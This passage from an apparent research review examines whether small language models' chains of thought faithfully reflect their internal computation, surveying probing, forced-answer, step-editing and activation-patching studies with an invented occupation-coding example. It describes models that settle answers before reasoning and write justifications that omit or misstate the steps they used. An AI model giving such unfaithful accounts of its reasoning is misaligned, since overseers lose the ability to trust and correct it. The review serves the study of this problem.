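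In *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer*, Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024) first described this backward method and supported it with interventions as well as correlations. Paths can be up to 15 links long, too long for a six-layer model to climb at one level per layer. They found that on long paths the model climbs from several nodes in parallel and, as a fallback, checks whether the current node's children are leaves and makes an informed guess. Maltoni and Ferrara removed a bias from the original training data and still found the backward method.

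The model works backwards because every node has only one parent but may have two children. Choosing the right child of the root requires finding which one leads to the leaf. Maltoni and Ferrara tested a model with only two layers, too few to trace much of the path before writing. It reached 54% accuracy when it had to write the path from root to leaf, but 99.7% when it could write from leaf to root, since each node it wrote then led directly to the next. *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (2025), a theoretical treatment of the same problem, constructs a one-layer model that writes the path from leaf to root one parent at a time, but uses a two-stage procedure to give it from root to leaf.

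Suppose the six-layer model could explain its answer in the style of the occupation example: "At 4, I keep 8 and drop 13. At 8, I keep 2 and drop 11." Both steps fit the tree and the path is correct, but the explanation would be unfaithful because the model never compared 8 with 13. It reached 8 by climbing from 2 to its parent. A reader might expect changes in the branch under 13 to affect the choice at 4, but the climb never visits that branch. A faithful explanation would start at 9 and list each parent in turn.

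The training examples contained only paths from the root down, but the model learned to compute them from the leaf up. Early in training, it predicted the last nodes of a path, near the leaf, much better than the first ones. Training a model on top-down explanations therefore does not guarantee that it will choose from the top down.

A model that recognises a data scientist from the advertisement could likewise fill in 15-2 and 15 afterwards, and "I drop 15-1" would then report a choice the model never made. But there are good reasons not to assume that instruction-tuned models work like this toy model. The toy model has 1.2 million parameters, about 400 times fewer than the smallest models considered here, and was trained only on numbered trees. Its prompt also names the leaf, whereas finding the leaf is the whole task in classification, and an advertisement may make the broad group obvious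 while leaving the occupation unclear. A model that can write a chain of thought can also do part of the search in text, so it doesn't have to complete the path within its layers.

Maltoni and Ferrara caution that larger models may not use the method found in a small transformer, the type of network behind nearly all language models. But their result shows that a model can produce a correct path from root to leaf by computing it from leaf to root.

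### Early commitment

With ordinary models, researchers can at least measure when the answer stops changing. Datta, Zhao and colleagues did this with forced answer completion in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026). They let a model write its reasoning, then cut the text after each sentence in turn, closed the reasoning there and made the model answer immediately. They also asked for an answer with no reasoning. The last change in the resulting series of answers to each problem marks the point at which the answer became stable.

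In the raw series, Qwen3-4B changed its answer an average of 3.59 times per multiple-choice question, often switching back within a few sentences. The researchers therefore also computed a smoothed series, in which a new answer counts only if it lasts for several sentences. The table shows how often the smoothed answer stayed the same throughout.

| Task | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
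| Choosing a tool from a list | 98.8% | 98.6% | 98.0% |
| Multiple choice, four options | 67.0% | 59.2% | 65.3% |
| Writing a search query | 63.0% | 74.5% | 79.8% |
| Mathematics with numeric answers | 23.5% | 24.8% | 27.3% |

Across all tasks, Qwen3-4B's answer changed in only 32% of cases, and the model wrote an average of 760 more tokens after the last change. Choosing an occupation from a list is most like choosing a tool or answering a multiple-choice question, so these results suggest the code for an easy advertisement would often be settled before Step 1.

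An unchanged answer is weaker evidence than the paper's title implies. If a question is easy, a model may give the right answer at once and then reach it again by reasoning, as a person might check a sum. That reasoning could still have corrected the first answer if it had been wrong. Forced answers also include guesses, because the model has to answer even when it has no settled preference.

### Answers computed along the way

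In *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2026) reached a seemingly opposite conclusion. They gave models short arithmetic problems such as "A=1+B, B=2+3; A=?" and three worked examples showing how to write the steps. They trained a separate probe for each token position and layer to read the value of each variable, and counted a value as available once a probe read it correctly more than 90% of the time.

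They tested nine models on this type of problem, seven of them with 14 billion parameters or fewer. Before those seven began their chain of thought, the best probes read the final answer correctly only 17.8% to 26.0% of the time. For four of the models, accuracy was exactly 17.8%, which is probably what a probe scores by always guessing the most common digit. During the chain, accuracy rose to 93.2% to 100%, and the values typically became readable a few tokens before the model wrote them. The intermediate value B, which takes only one addition, was partly readable before the chain began, at 28.9% to 56.1%.

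The researchers replaced the model's internal states with states from another problem. Replacing states within the chain could change the final answer, while replacing those in the question had little effect. They conclude that the chain is faithful, meaning that the answer depends on it, but leave open whether the states before the chain had already determined the chain's content.

One problem type in the study included a variable that the answer did not need. The probes read its value correctly at most 44% of the time, so the model may never have worked it out. Similarly, a model might write that it considered and rejected a branch such as 15-1 when it never evaluated it.

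### Whether the two findings conflict

The difference comes mainly from the tasks. Datta and colleagues tested the same three small models with the same method on mathematics and tool selection. The models changed their answers on about three quarters of the mathematics problems, which agrees with Kudo and colleagues' findings, but almost never on tool selection. Kudo and colleagues also point out that studies which found early answers often used questions that a model can answer from facts or common sense, without writing any steps. They designed their own problems to require those steps.

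Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, found the same contrast within one study, using probes and forced answers. On easy questions that mostly test recall, they could read the final answer from the models' internal states long before the written reasoning revealed it, but on hard science questions that need several steps, they found genuine reasoning. Their two models have 120 and 671 billion parameters, so the contrast is not limited to small models.

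The multiple-choice format does not by itself make a model commit to an answer early. *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning* (2026) examined a model trained on another model's reasoning about medical exam questions with four options. If the model picked an option first and justified it afterwards, it should give that option a high probability before writing anything and keep to it throughout. The study found the opposite. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) tested for early answers by stopping models after their first step. At that point, the models correctly answered fewer than 5% of the problems they eventually got right.

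The methods also measure different things. A forced answer shows the answer the model would give if it had to stop at that point, while Kudo and colleagues' probes show whether the correct value is easy to read from the model's states. A model can produce an answer before a probe can read it reliably, and its states can contain an answer that it doesn't yet give. This probably explains some of the difference in results, but it cannot explain why a single method gave such different results on mathematics and tool selection.

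In the occupation example, the written steps probably affect the answer for some advertisements more than others. The model's answer may be fixed before Step 1 if the advertisement clearly describes a data scientist, but the steps are more likely to affect it if the duties are split evenly between data science and statistics. No known study has tested this, but a simple test would be to ask the model for the full code straight after the advertisement and again after each step.

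### Gradual commitment in elimination puzzles

In *Many Solutions, One Answer*, Hou and Tang (2026) studied a task closer to elimination. Each of five items must be given a different one of five values, and a list of facts such as "E1 is not in V2" rules out some combinations. Each puzzle has two, four or six valid solutions, so a lack of other right answers can't explain why a model keeps returning to the same one.

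Hou and Tang gave each model 24 puzzles with four or six solutions each. They took one completed response to each puzzle, cut its reasoning at every tenth of its length, and had the model continue 16 times from each cut. They defined commitment as the share of continuations that ended in the original solution. For Qwen3-1.7B, the only small model of the three, median commitment first reached 90% at 40% of the way through the reasoning for puzzles with four solutions, and at 70% for puzzles with six. For gpt-oss-20b, it first reached 90% at 80% of the way through for both. Some continuations would end in the original solution even if the model had not yet settled on it, because the models produce some solutions more often than others. In puzzles with six solutions, the most common one made up 58% to 72% of valid answers.

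Commitment often jumped when the model first tried a value, for example by writing "Suppose E4 = V2". In Qwen3-1.7B, it rose by 44 points between the last cut before this trial and the first cut after it. The model seems to commit largely by guessing a value and following up the guess. If small models classify occupations this way, the decisive step would be "suppose this is a data scientist", and a justification that listed only eliminations would omit it.

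Hou and Tang stress that these results describe the written reasoning and do not establish how the models compute their answers. They have other evidence that Qwen3-1.7B needed to write something, because its share of valid answers fell by 86 points when it had to answer without reasoning. In that test, the researchers also filled in the start of the answer and allowed only 48 tokens, so the missing reasoning may not account for the whole drop.

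### Whether the model computed the step it names

A model that settles on an answer early can still justify it accurately if the justification describes the steps the model took internally. In NeuroFaith, Bhan and colleagues tested for this in explanations that models wrote after answering questions such as one about *Persona* and its director.

A second model, Qwen3-32B, extracts the intermediate person or thing from the explanation. The researchers then take internal states from the last token of the starting item, here the film's title, because earlier work found that models work out the intermediate step there. They use Patchscopes, a method that has the model itself put these states into words, and check whether the name from the explanation appears in them. The table adds a larger model, Gemma-2-27B, for comparison. "Right step" means the correct intermediate person or thing.

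| Model | Right answers | Right step in explanation* | Right step in internal states* | Faithful, right answers | Faithful, wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 7.1% | 58.0% | 48.3% | 48.4% | 57.6% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 16.6% | 74.0% | 58.5% | 60.8% | 55.0% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 22.3% | 77.8% | 64.9% | 68.8% | 60.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 21.2% | 70.2% | 52.9% | 51.1% | 32.6% |

\* Among questions the model answered correctly.

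Larger Gemma models explained their right answers more faithfully, but the faithfulness of explanations for wrong answers showed no steady trend with size. Mistral-7B answered almost as many questions correctly as Gemma-2-27B, yet its explanations of right answers were only slightly more faithful than those of Gemma-2-2B. For right answers, the gap between correct explanations and correct internal steps was 9.7 points in the 2B Gemma model, 15.5 in the 9B and 12.9 in the 27B, although Bhan and colleagues write that this gap shrinks as models grow.

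Even when the models answered correctly, the decoder found the right intermediate step in only 48% to 65% of cases. Bhan and colleagues suggest that a model may sometimes link the film to the country without using the director, which would be like going from the advertisement to 15-2051 without choosing a group. The decoder may also have missed some steps.

They also tested classification, which is closer to the occupation task, by having the models label news articles and legal clauses and then explain each label. This time they intervened, removing the direction that matched each concept in an explanation from the model's internal states and checking whether the probability of the label changed. The faithfulness score is the share of concepts whose removal changed it. For correctly labelled news articles, the score was 54.6% for Gemma-2-2B, 96.0% for the 9B model and 74.0% for the 27B.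 For legal clauses it fell slightly with size, from 58.9% to 56.0% and 53.0%, while Mistral-7B scored 94.8%. Size was therefore a poor predictor of faithfulness in classification. The score also ignores order, so an explanation that named the right concepts would still score well even if the model had used them in a different sequence.

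## What happens to the answer when a written step is edited

Suppose a researcher rewrites Step 2 of the invented justification to keep 15-1 (computer occupations) instead of 15-2 (mathematical science). If the answer depends on that step, the model should now choose a code under 15-1, perhaps the one for computer programmers. The researcher also has to delete Step 3, which names 15-2051, because the model could otherwise copy that code regardless of Step 2. The model can then either answer at once or write the rest of its reasoning first. Letting it continue allows the edit to affect the later steps, but also allows the model to undo the edit.

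Checking whether the answer changes is a coarse measure, because an edit can weaken an answer without replacing it. The log-probability drop captures this:

$$\text{drop}=\log p(\text{answer}\mid\text{question, original steps})-\log p(\text{answer}\mid\text{question, edited steps})$$

The drop is measured in the natural log probability of the model's original answer. If the probability of 15-2051 falls from 0.95 to 0.60, the drop is 0.46, although 15-2051 is still the most likely code. If it falls to 0.05, the drop is 2.94. A negative value means the edit made the original answer more likely. The drop does not show where the probability went, and an edit that merely confuses the model can produce as large a drop as one that moves the model to 15-1. A researcher therefore also needs to check which answer replaced the original.

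### Early tests on larger models

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) introduced several of these tests in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. They worked mainly with a 175-billion-parameter model and eight sets of multiple-choice questions. They either cut the chain of thought after each sentence and asked the model for an answer, or inserted a mistake into one sentence and let the model continue from there.

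The chain of reasoning changed the answer more than 60% of the time on algebra word problems, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions. The tasks ranked in almost the same order when mistakes were inserted into the chain as when it was truncated.

Two further tests checked for other ways a chain could help without being a true account. Paraphrasing the steps left accuracy about the same, so their exact wording probably did not contain hidden useful information. Replacing the steps with rows of dots worked no better than having no steps, so extra computing time alone did not explain why the chain helped.

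Lanham and colleagues also reported that smaller models often reason more faithfully. They measured faithfulness by how often writing a chain of thought changed a model's answer. The 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer more often than the 175-billion-parameter model on seven of the eight tasks, but it also changed its answer more often than the models smaller than itself on six. Those smaller models gained little or no accuracy from reasoning. The finding is therefore mostly a comparison of 13 billion and 175 billion parameters, and it gives no reason to expect a 2-billion-parameter model to be more faithful than a 13-billion-parameter one.

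One of their examples shows a weakness of free-form edits. The model had calculated that 24% of 30% is 7.2%, which was one of the options. The edit changed 24% to 20%, which gives 6%. That was not an option, and the model chose 4.67%. Its answer clearly depended on the text, but there was no correct option to compare it with.

### Edits that imply one correct decision

Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Chain*, solved this problem by choosing tasks in which a fixed rule turns the written steps into a decision. Depending on the task, the models filled in a rubric to grade a chemistry answer, completed a yes-or-no checklist to judge a claim, wrote a query to check a statement against a table, or traced a short Python function line by line to predict its output. Developers increasingly ask models for structured steps like these because people can inspect and correct them.

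The researchers let each model write its steps and its decision. They then introduced an error if the steps were right, or corrected the steps if they were wrong. They put the edited steps in the model's own reply, left the question unchanged, and had the model complete only the decision.

In one example, Qwen3 8B marked seven of eight rubric items as true and gave a grade of 7. The researchers changed one item to false, and the model gave a 6, as it should. In another example, the model marked four items as true but gave a 6, so its grade did not match its rubric. When given the corrected rubric, which had two true items, it gave a 2.

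Two scores summarise the results:

$$F_{\mathrm{ID}}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}[C(m_i)=y_i]$$

$$F_{\mathrm{Strong}}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}[C(m_i)=y_i\ \text{and}\ C(m_i^{*})=y_i^{*}]$$

*m* is the model's own set of steps, *y* is its decision, and *C* is the rule that computes the decision from the steps. The starred versions are the edited steps and the decision the model makes after the edit. *F*<sub>ID</sub> is the share of cases in which the model's decision matches its own steps, and *F*<sub>Strong</sub> is the share in which it also matches the edited ones. *F*<sub>Strong</sub> divided by *F*<sub>ID</sub> is therefore the share of initially consistent cases in which the model also followed the edit. The table gives *F*<sub>ID</sub> and this ratio for the nine small models and one larger one.

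| Model | Grading: consistent | Of those, followed edit | Claims: consistent | Of those, followed edit | Code: consistent | Of those, followed edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 44% | 39% | 77% | 78% | 26% | 50% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 58% | 38% | 72% | 57% | 30% | 60% |
| Falcon 3 3B | 43% | 58% | 85% | 88% | 42% | 62% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 28% | 18% | 13% | 62% | 23% | 61% |
| Qwen3 4B | 92% | 74% | 84% | 77% | 48% | 33% |
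| Falcon 3 7B | 76% | 72% | 87% | 87% | 46% | 63% |
| Qwen3 8B | 63% | 83% | 72% | 43% | 55% | 55% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 35% | 77% | 51% | 51% | 32% | 69% |
| Qwen3 14B | 82% | 82% | 86% | 53% | 54% | 41% |
| Qwen3 32B (larger) | 85% | 88% | 85% | 59% | 66% | 36% |

In the table-checking task, the small models' decisions matched their own queries less than half the time, which leaves little to test.

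Qwen3 14B's verdicts on claims matched its checklists 86% of the time, but when the researchers edited a checklist, the verdict changed to match in only about half of the cases. Agreement between steps and answer is therefore weak evidence that the steps determined the answer. The figure of about half may still overstate the checklist's influence, because there are only two possible verdicts and a model that became unsure could pick the matching one by chance.

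The larger Qwen models followed edited rubrics more reliably than the smallest, but they showed no such improvement on code. Somov and colleagues attribute the difference to whether the model needs the steps. A grade depends on adding up the rubric, and without one, models averaged only 27% accuracy. They judged 82% of claims correctly without a checklist, so they could ignore it and work from the evidence. An occupation task looks more like judging claims, because the advertisement stays in the prompt and the model can choose an occupation code directly from the duties.

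Models also followed edits that introduced an error more often than edits that corrected one, so a person who corrects Step 2 may not fix a wrong classification. The comparison is not quite fair, though, because all the corrections were on items the model had got wrong, which are likely to be harder.

When the researchers had the model pass its steps to a program that computed the decision, the gap between the two scores fell below three percentage points in most cases. The main exceptions were on grading, where a gap of 26 points remained for Gemma 2 2B and 18 for Falcon 3 3B. Somov and colleagues conclude that much of the original gap came from difficulty applying the rule. That would explain less of the gap on SOC codes, where the rule only requires the answer to start with the digits of the chosen branch. When a program computes the decision, the model only has to copy the edited steps,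 so the result doesn't show that the model would rely on them when making the decision itself.

Telling Qwen3 8B to treat the edited steps as the ultimate truth raised *F*<sub>Strong</sub> from 52% to 63% on grading but lowered it from 31% to 21% on claims. Training the model on pairs of answers, one that followed an edit and one that ignored it, raised *F*<sub>Strong</sub> on grading to 73%. On claims, the same training improved accuracy from 63% to 92% but left *F*<sub>Strong</sub> at 29%, so the model became much better at the task without depending more on its checklist.

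### Editing Step 2 in a hundred advertisements

The same method works for occupations, except that the edit to Step 2 implies a branch instead of a single code. Suppose a researcher collects 100 advertisements for which a model kept 15-2 and answered with a code under it. For each one, the researcher changes Step 2 to "The main task is building computer systems, so I keep 15-1 and drop 15-2", deletes everything after it, and lets the model continue. The researcher edits the reason as well as the codes because otherwise the two would contradict each other, and the contradiction might affect the model's answer.

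As a control, the researcher uses the same 100 advertisements but adds an irrelevant remark to Step 2, such as "The post is full-time", and cuts the text at the same place. The counts below are invented.

| Answer after the edit | Step 2 switched to 15-1 | Irrelevant remark added |
|---|---|---|
| A code under 15-1 | 46 | 9 |
| The original code | 44 | 84 |
| Another code under 15-2 | 6 | 5 |
| Any other code | 4 | 2 |

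After the edit to Step 2, the answer changed in 56% of cases, but ten of those answers did not move to 15-1, so they are no evidence that the model followed the new choice. In the control, nine answers moved to 15-1 even though Step 2 still kept 15-2. Some advertisements are close calls, and rewriting the rest of the text can be enough to change the answer. The better estimate of the edit's effect is therefore 46 − 9 = 37 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 11 points for samples of this size.

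The researcher could then repeat the test for Steps 1 and 3 and use the log-probability drop to check whether the 44 unchanged answers had become less certain.

### Which steps matter most

Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, corrupted one step at a time to find out where in a chain the answer is most sensitive. Their measure, normalised logit difference decay (NLDD), is a relative of the log-probability drop. A logit is the raw score that a model gives a token before it converts the scores into probabilities. The margin is the correct answer's logit minus that of its strongest rival, and NLDD is the percentage of the margin that the corruption removes:

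$$\mathrm{NLDD}=100\times\frac{\text{margin}_{\text{original}}-\text{margin}_{\text{corrupted}}}{|\text{margin}_{\text{original}}|}$$

If the margin falls from 4 to 1, NLDD is 75. A value above 100 means the correct answer has lost its lead, and a value below 0 means the corruption has increased that lead. The paper also divides both margins by a constant for each model to make models comparable, but the constant cancels out of the formula.

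The experiment used three small models and 100 examples of each of three tasks. The models had to choose the next closing bracket in a sequence, follow a chain of invented categories (such as "Sam is a zumpus and all zumpus are impus, so Sam is an impus"), and solve grade-school mathematics problems. The table gives the average NLDD and, in brackets, the step where corruption had the largest effect.

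| Model | Closing brackets | Category chains | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.0 (11 of 12) | 20.6 (16 of 16) | 96.7 (6 of 8) |
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 9.5 (11 of 12) | 84.3 (16 of 16) | 96.1 (5 of 8) |
| Gemma 2 9B | 12.5 (9 of 12) | −52.5 (11 of 16) | 61.5 (6 of 8) |

The category chains are the closest to an occupation tree, and the models differed most on them. Gemma answered 99% of these questions correctly, but corrupting a step made it more confident in the right answer. Ye and colleagues conclude that Gemma had worked out the answer without the chain, and that the chain interfered. They also deleted every step after the corrupted one, which may explain part of the effect.

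Ye and colleagues call the most sensitive step the "reasoning horizon" and place it consistently at 70–85% of the chain, after which steps contribute little or do harm. Their step counts do not support this range, since only three of the nine combinations in the table fall within it and two peak at the last step. Even if the range held, a three-step justification would be too short to have a step in it.

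Other experiments found that early edits matter more. The results probably differ because of what happens after the edit. Ye and colleagues read off the answer immediately, and a late step often nearly states that answer. When a model can continue writing, an early error can spread through more steps.

### Ruling out the right answer

No known study has edited eliminations in a hierarchy of options to test whether small models' answers follow them. The closest, *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (Jia and Mu, 2026), tested three small models on ordinary questions. It took chains of thought that had led to a correct answer, altered one step, deleted everything after it and let the model continue. One of the edits wrongly rules out the correct answer, much as eliminating group 15-2 rules out 15-2051, a code within that group.

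After this edit, Gemma 2 9B answered incorrectly in 26.4% of cases on four-option exam questions, so in almost three quarters of cases it still chose an option eliminated in its own text. On a set of harder reasoning tasks, it answered incorrectly in 43.4% of cases.

The table shows how often Jia and Mu classed a continuation as following the error, with all kinds of edit combined.

| Model | Grade-school maths | Exam questions | Hard reasoning |
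|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 3.9% | 22.3% | 40.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12.4% | 62.8% | 65.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 5.1% | 2.7% | 16.8% |

The figures for hard reasoning are probably too high. Two people checked 35 continuations from these tasks that the scoring program had labelled as following the error, and they confirmed only 60% of the labels. In the rest, the model had ignored the edit and the program had failed to detect its correct answer. The same check supported the labels for exam questions.

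Jia and Mu argue that a model depends on its written steps more when a question is hard for it. Their best evidence comes from the exam questions, which share one format across subjects. Gemma followed the error in 7.5% of cases in high-school psychology, where it does well, and in 53.7% of cases on little-known global facts. This fits the findings on early commitment, where models settled on answers to easy questions before reasoning but changed their answers to hard ones.

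The DeepSeek model, trained to reason at length, was an exception to this pattern because it rarely followed an error, even on tasks where it was often wrong. Across Gemma's results, errors a quarter of the way through the chain led to wrong answers 33.5% of the time, compared with 22.5% for errors three quarters of the way through.

### Models that copy any error

A high score on an editing test can mean that the model accepts whatever text it receives. In *Fragile Thoughts*, Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) gave 13 models partial solutions to grade-school mathematics problems, either correct or with a wrong calculation inserted, and had the models finish them. The error mostly had little effect on the larger models' accuracy, but small models lost a great deal. A separate condition added irrelevant remarks instead of an error.

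| Model | Correct start | With wrong calculation | Correct start (second set) | With irrelevant remarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3B | 80% | 22% | 99% | 93% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 95% | 39% | 95% | 97% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96% | 61% | 89% | 89% |
| Ministral 8B | 98% | 69% | 96% | 99% |

The added remarks had little effect, which suggests that the errors themselves changed the answers. The remarks are an imperfect control, since at least one of the texts with added remarks still contained the final answer.

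Ministral 3B looks faithful under the editing test because its answers depend on the written steps. But the test covers only the link from the text to the answer, as Jia and Mu stress about their own results. It cannot show why the model wrote a step. A model might keep 15-2 because an earlier example in the prompt did, give a sensible reason about modelling instead, and then use that text to reach 15-2051. Editing Step 2 would change the answer even though the stated reason was false. *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (2025) labels steps that the model follows to its answer "true-thinking", which is more than such a test can show.

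The effect of an error also seems to depend on where the text comes from. A wrong calculation lowered Llama 3.1 8B's score by 35 points in this experiment, while Jia and Mu found that the same model followed only 12.4% of errors on problems from the same collection. They altered the model's own reasoning, whereas Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal gave the model part of a reference solution to complete. A model may treat a supplied solution as an instruction.

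### Models that correct the edit

A low score is just as ambiguous, because a model may openly correct the error. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (von Recum, Girrbach and Akata, 2026), nine open models trained to reason at length, from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, recovered from most edits to their reasoning, and the larger ones recovered more often. Expressions of doubt such as "wait" or "let me check" were central to recovery. Some edits more than tripled the length of the reasoning.

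In the invented experiment, suppose that in 30 of the 44 cases with an unchanged answer, the model wrote something like "Wait, the main task is modelling, so 15-2 is the right group". The justification would then include the correction, and its final version would lead to the answer. In the other 14 cases, suppose the model did not correct 15-1 but still answered with a code under 15-2. Only these 14 cases clearly show that the written steps did not determine the answer, so a researcher has to read the continuations as well as count the codes.

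Kang, Musker and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger’s CoT*, made this distinction for GPT-OSS-20B, a reasoning model somewhat above the small range. It had to add two three-digit numbers in steps, and the researchers changed a digit in one of them. They labelled 60 of its continuations by hand:

- In 73.3%, the model pointed out the error and corrected it.
- In 3.3%, it carried the error through to a wrong sum.
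- In 10.0%, it turned the error into part of a detour that still reached the right sum, for example by rewriting 252 + 175 as 252 + 500 − 325.
- In 13.3%, it reasoned with the error but gave the right sum without acknowledging the conflict.

The detours and unexplained right answers suggest that the model got the sum from somewhere other than the written steps and fitted the text to it. Kang and colleagues caution that even when the model openly corrects an error, it may have noticed the error only because it already had the answer.

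### Edits that change how the model works

The edit may also change the process it is meant to measure. When Kang and colleagues looked only at the number directly after an edit, it matched the edited text 39.3% of the time on average. For one of the additions, it matched only 21.1% of the time, which would normally suggest that the model rarely uses that step.

The researchers then examined attention, the mechanism that determines how much a model draws on each earlier token. They reran the edited problems but forced the model to use attention patterns recorded from other, unedited problems. The next number now matched the edited text 73.3% of the time. With patterns recorded from edited problems, the figure was 14.7%, so forcing a pattern did not by itself cause the increase.

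The model apparently detects that something is wrong and relies less on the altered number, so 21.1% may greatly understate how much it depends on that step without an edit. The evidence comes mainly from one step of a simple task in one model, and it relies on combining edited text with an attention pattern that the model would not have used for that text. But it means that an unchanged answer after an edit does not prove that the original step had no effect.

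This problem is likely to be worst for clear advertisements, where a Step 2 that keeps 15-1 contradicts the listed duties. Advertisements that could reasonably belong to either group would make the edit harder to detect, but they would also produce more changes by chance, which makes the control with an irrelevant remark more important.

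## What happens to the answer when internal states or weights are changed

Models often detect edits to their reasoning, which can change how they use the edited step. Researchers can avoid this problem by leaving the text alone and changing either the model's internal states while it runs or its weights.

### Copying internal states from one run to another

In activation patching, a researcher saves internal states from one run of a model and copies them into another. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain it with the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". The researcher saves the model's states from the Louvre prompt, then copies some of them into a run on the Colosseum prompt. If "Paris" becomes more likely and "Rome" less likely, the copied states carried information about the landmark. Copying states that only encode that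 the text is English would not have this effect, because they are much the same in both runs.

For the data scientist post, the researcher would need a second advertisement, different only in its main duty, that leads the model to write "I keep 15-1" in Step 2. The researcher would then copy the states at "15-1" over those at "15-2" in the original run. The visible text would still show 15-2, so if the model chose a code under 15-1, it probably took the group from its internal states at Step 2.

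Editing the text cannot show this as precisely. The answer may change after an edit because the model rereads a step that no longer fits the advertisement. An edit also changes the step at every layer at once, so it doesn't show where in the model the step has its effect.

### Steps that carry the answer

In *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026) designed a task in which every patch has one predicted result. The prompt lists facts about invented names, in the form "The r of X is Y". The model has to follow a chain of two to six facts from a starting name, writing each name it reaches as a numbered step.

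Suppose the facts lead from A to B and from B to C, so the model writes B as Step 1 and answers C. The researchers also run the model on a prompt whose first fact leads from A to D, and save its internal states where it writes D. They then patch the original run by replacing the states at B with the saved ones. The original prompt includes a fact that leads from D to E, so a model that relies on Step 1 should now answer E. The load-bearing rate is the share of patches that produce the predicted answer. A patch that merely disrupted the model would rarely produce E.

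| | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-1.7B |
|---|---|---|
| Problems solved in the right format (of 250) | 224 | 120 |
| Load-bearing rate | 76.9% | 54.8% |
| Same switch after editing the text | 88.2% | 67.6% |
| Gap on matched items | 11.4 points | 9.9 points |
| Load-bearing rate, chains of two facts to six | 75–79% throughout | 68.4% falling to 29.7% |

The controls support the result for Qwen3-4B, which the researchers patched mainly at layer 8 of 36. Copying the same states to a random position produced the predicted answer in only 11.3% of cases, and copying them after the model had answered never produced it. When the researchers inserted a name from a different problem, the model answered with that name in 1% to 15% of cases, so it was not simply repeating inserted names. Patching the fact in the prompt instead of the written step switched 83% of answers, which gives a rough ceiling for the method.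 Patching the written steps reached 93% of that ceiling by these figures, although the paper reports about 96%.

Longer chains reduced the rate only for the smaller model. In contrast, models in Jia and Mu's editing experiments depended more on their steps when questions were hard. But these are different kinds of difficulty, because a longer chain needs no extra knowledge. Qwen3-1.7B also solved fewer than half of the problems, and the researchers could test only the ones it solved.

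Text editing gave higher rates than patching throughout. On Qwen3-4B's matched items, 111 answers switched only after the text edit and 14 only after the patch. The gap was widest on the easiest problems, at 20.2 points for chains of two facts compared with 6.6 for chains of six. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane conclude that text editing overstates faithfulness and that its scores are upper bounds.

Part of the gap may instead arise because the patch changes less than the text edit does. A text edit replaces the name at every layer, whereas a patch at layer 8 leaves the original name in the layers below, where it can still affect how the model processes later words. The share of steps that Qwen3-4B relied on could therefore lie between the two figures.

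The rates would probably be lower for job advertisements, where the model can choose a code straight from the duties.

### The drop in probability and its control

Sathyanarayanan, Nagarsekar and Rathore (2026), in *Bypassing the Rationale*, needed no predicted answer. They ran models on a prompt with reasoning and on the same question without it, then copied states from the second run over the reasoning in the first. As in the editing tests, the measure is the log-probability drop, here for a reference answer *y*:

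$$\Delta_{\text{reasoning}}=\max\bigl(0,\ \log P(y\mid x)-\log P(y\mid x,\ \text{reasoning positions patched})\bigr)$$

$$\Delta_{\text{control}}=\max\bigl(0,\ \log P(y\mid x)-\log P(y\mid x,\ \text{random positions patched})\bigr)$$

Here *x* is the prompt with reasoning. The control patches the same number of random positions outside the reasoning, to measure how much any patch of that size disturbs the model. An index for each layer combines the two drops, and is zero if the control drop is as large as the reasoning drop or larger:

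$$\text{index}=\frac{\Delta_{\text{reasoning}}-\Delta_{\text{control}}}{\Delta_{\text{reasoning}}+\Delta_{\text{control}}}$$

A reasoning drop of 0.9 and a control drop of 0.3 give an index of 0.5. The index measures how specific the effect is to the reasoning, not how large it is. With the paper's thresholds, a reasoning drop of 0.001 gives an index of 1 if the control drop is zero.

The table shows results for 20 yes-or-no questions that need general knowledge. It omits Phi-2 and Qwen3-0.6B because the paper prints the same figures for both, apparently by mistake.

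| Model | Index, average over layers | Layers with an effect, average per question |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-mini-MoE-instruct | 0.123 | 27.0% |
| Phi-4-mini-reasoning | 0.082 | 12.7% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.056 | 8.2% |
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct | 0.045 | 5.1% |
| DialoGPT-large | 0.014 | 1.9% |
| Phi-1.5 | 0.009 | 1.3% |
| Phi-4 | 0.007 | 0.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.001 | 0.1% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.000 | 0.0% |

Phi-4-mini-reasoning scored far above Phi-4, a model nearly four times its size, and the researchers attribute this to the smaller model's training for reasoning. They report results on 20 grade-school maths problems only for DialoGPT-large, an older conversation model. The index ranged from 0 to 0.87 on these problems, with five at 0. On ten questions about common misconceptions, the index was almost always zero, which they interpret as a sign that the model bypassed its reasoning. But those prompts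 contained only the phrase "Let's think step by step" and no reasoning steps for the model to bypass.

For the other two tasks, the reasoning came from the datasets, not the models, so the results concern how models use supplied text. The patch also copies states by position. In the shorter prompt, the positions just after the question contain the final answer line, so the patch may insert the answer into the reasoning and hide a drop.

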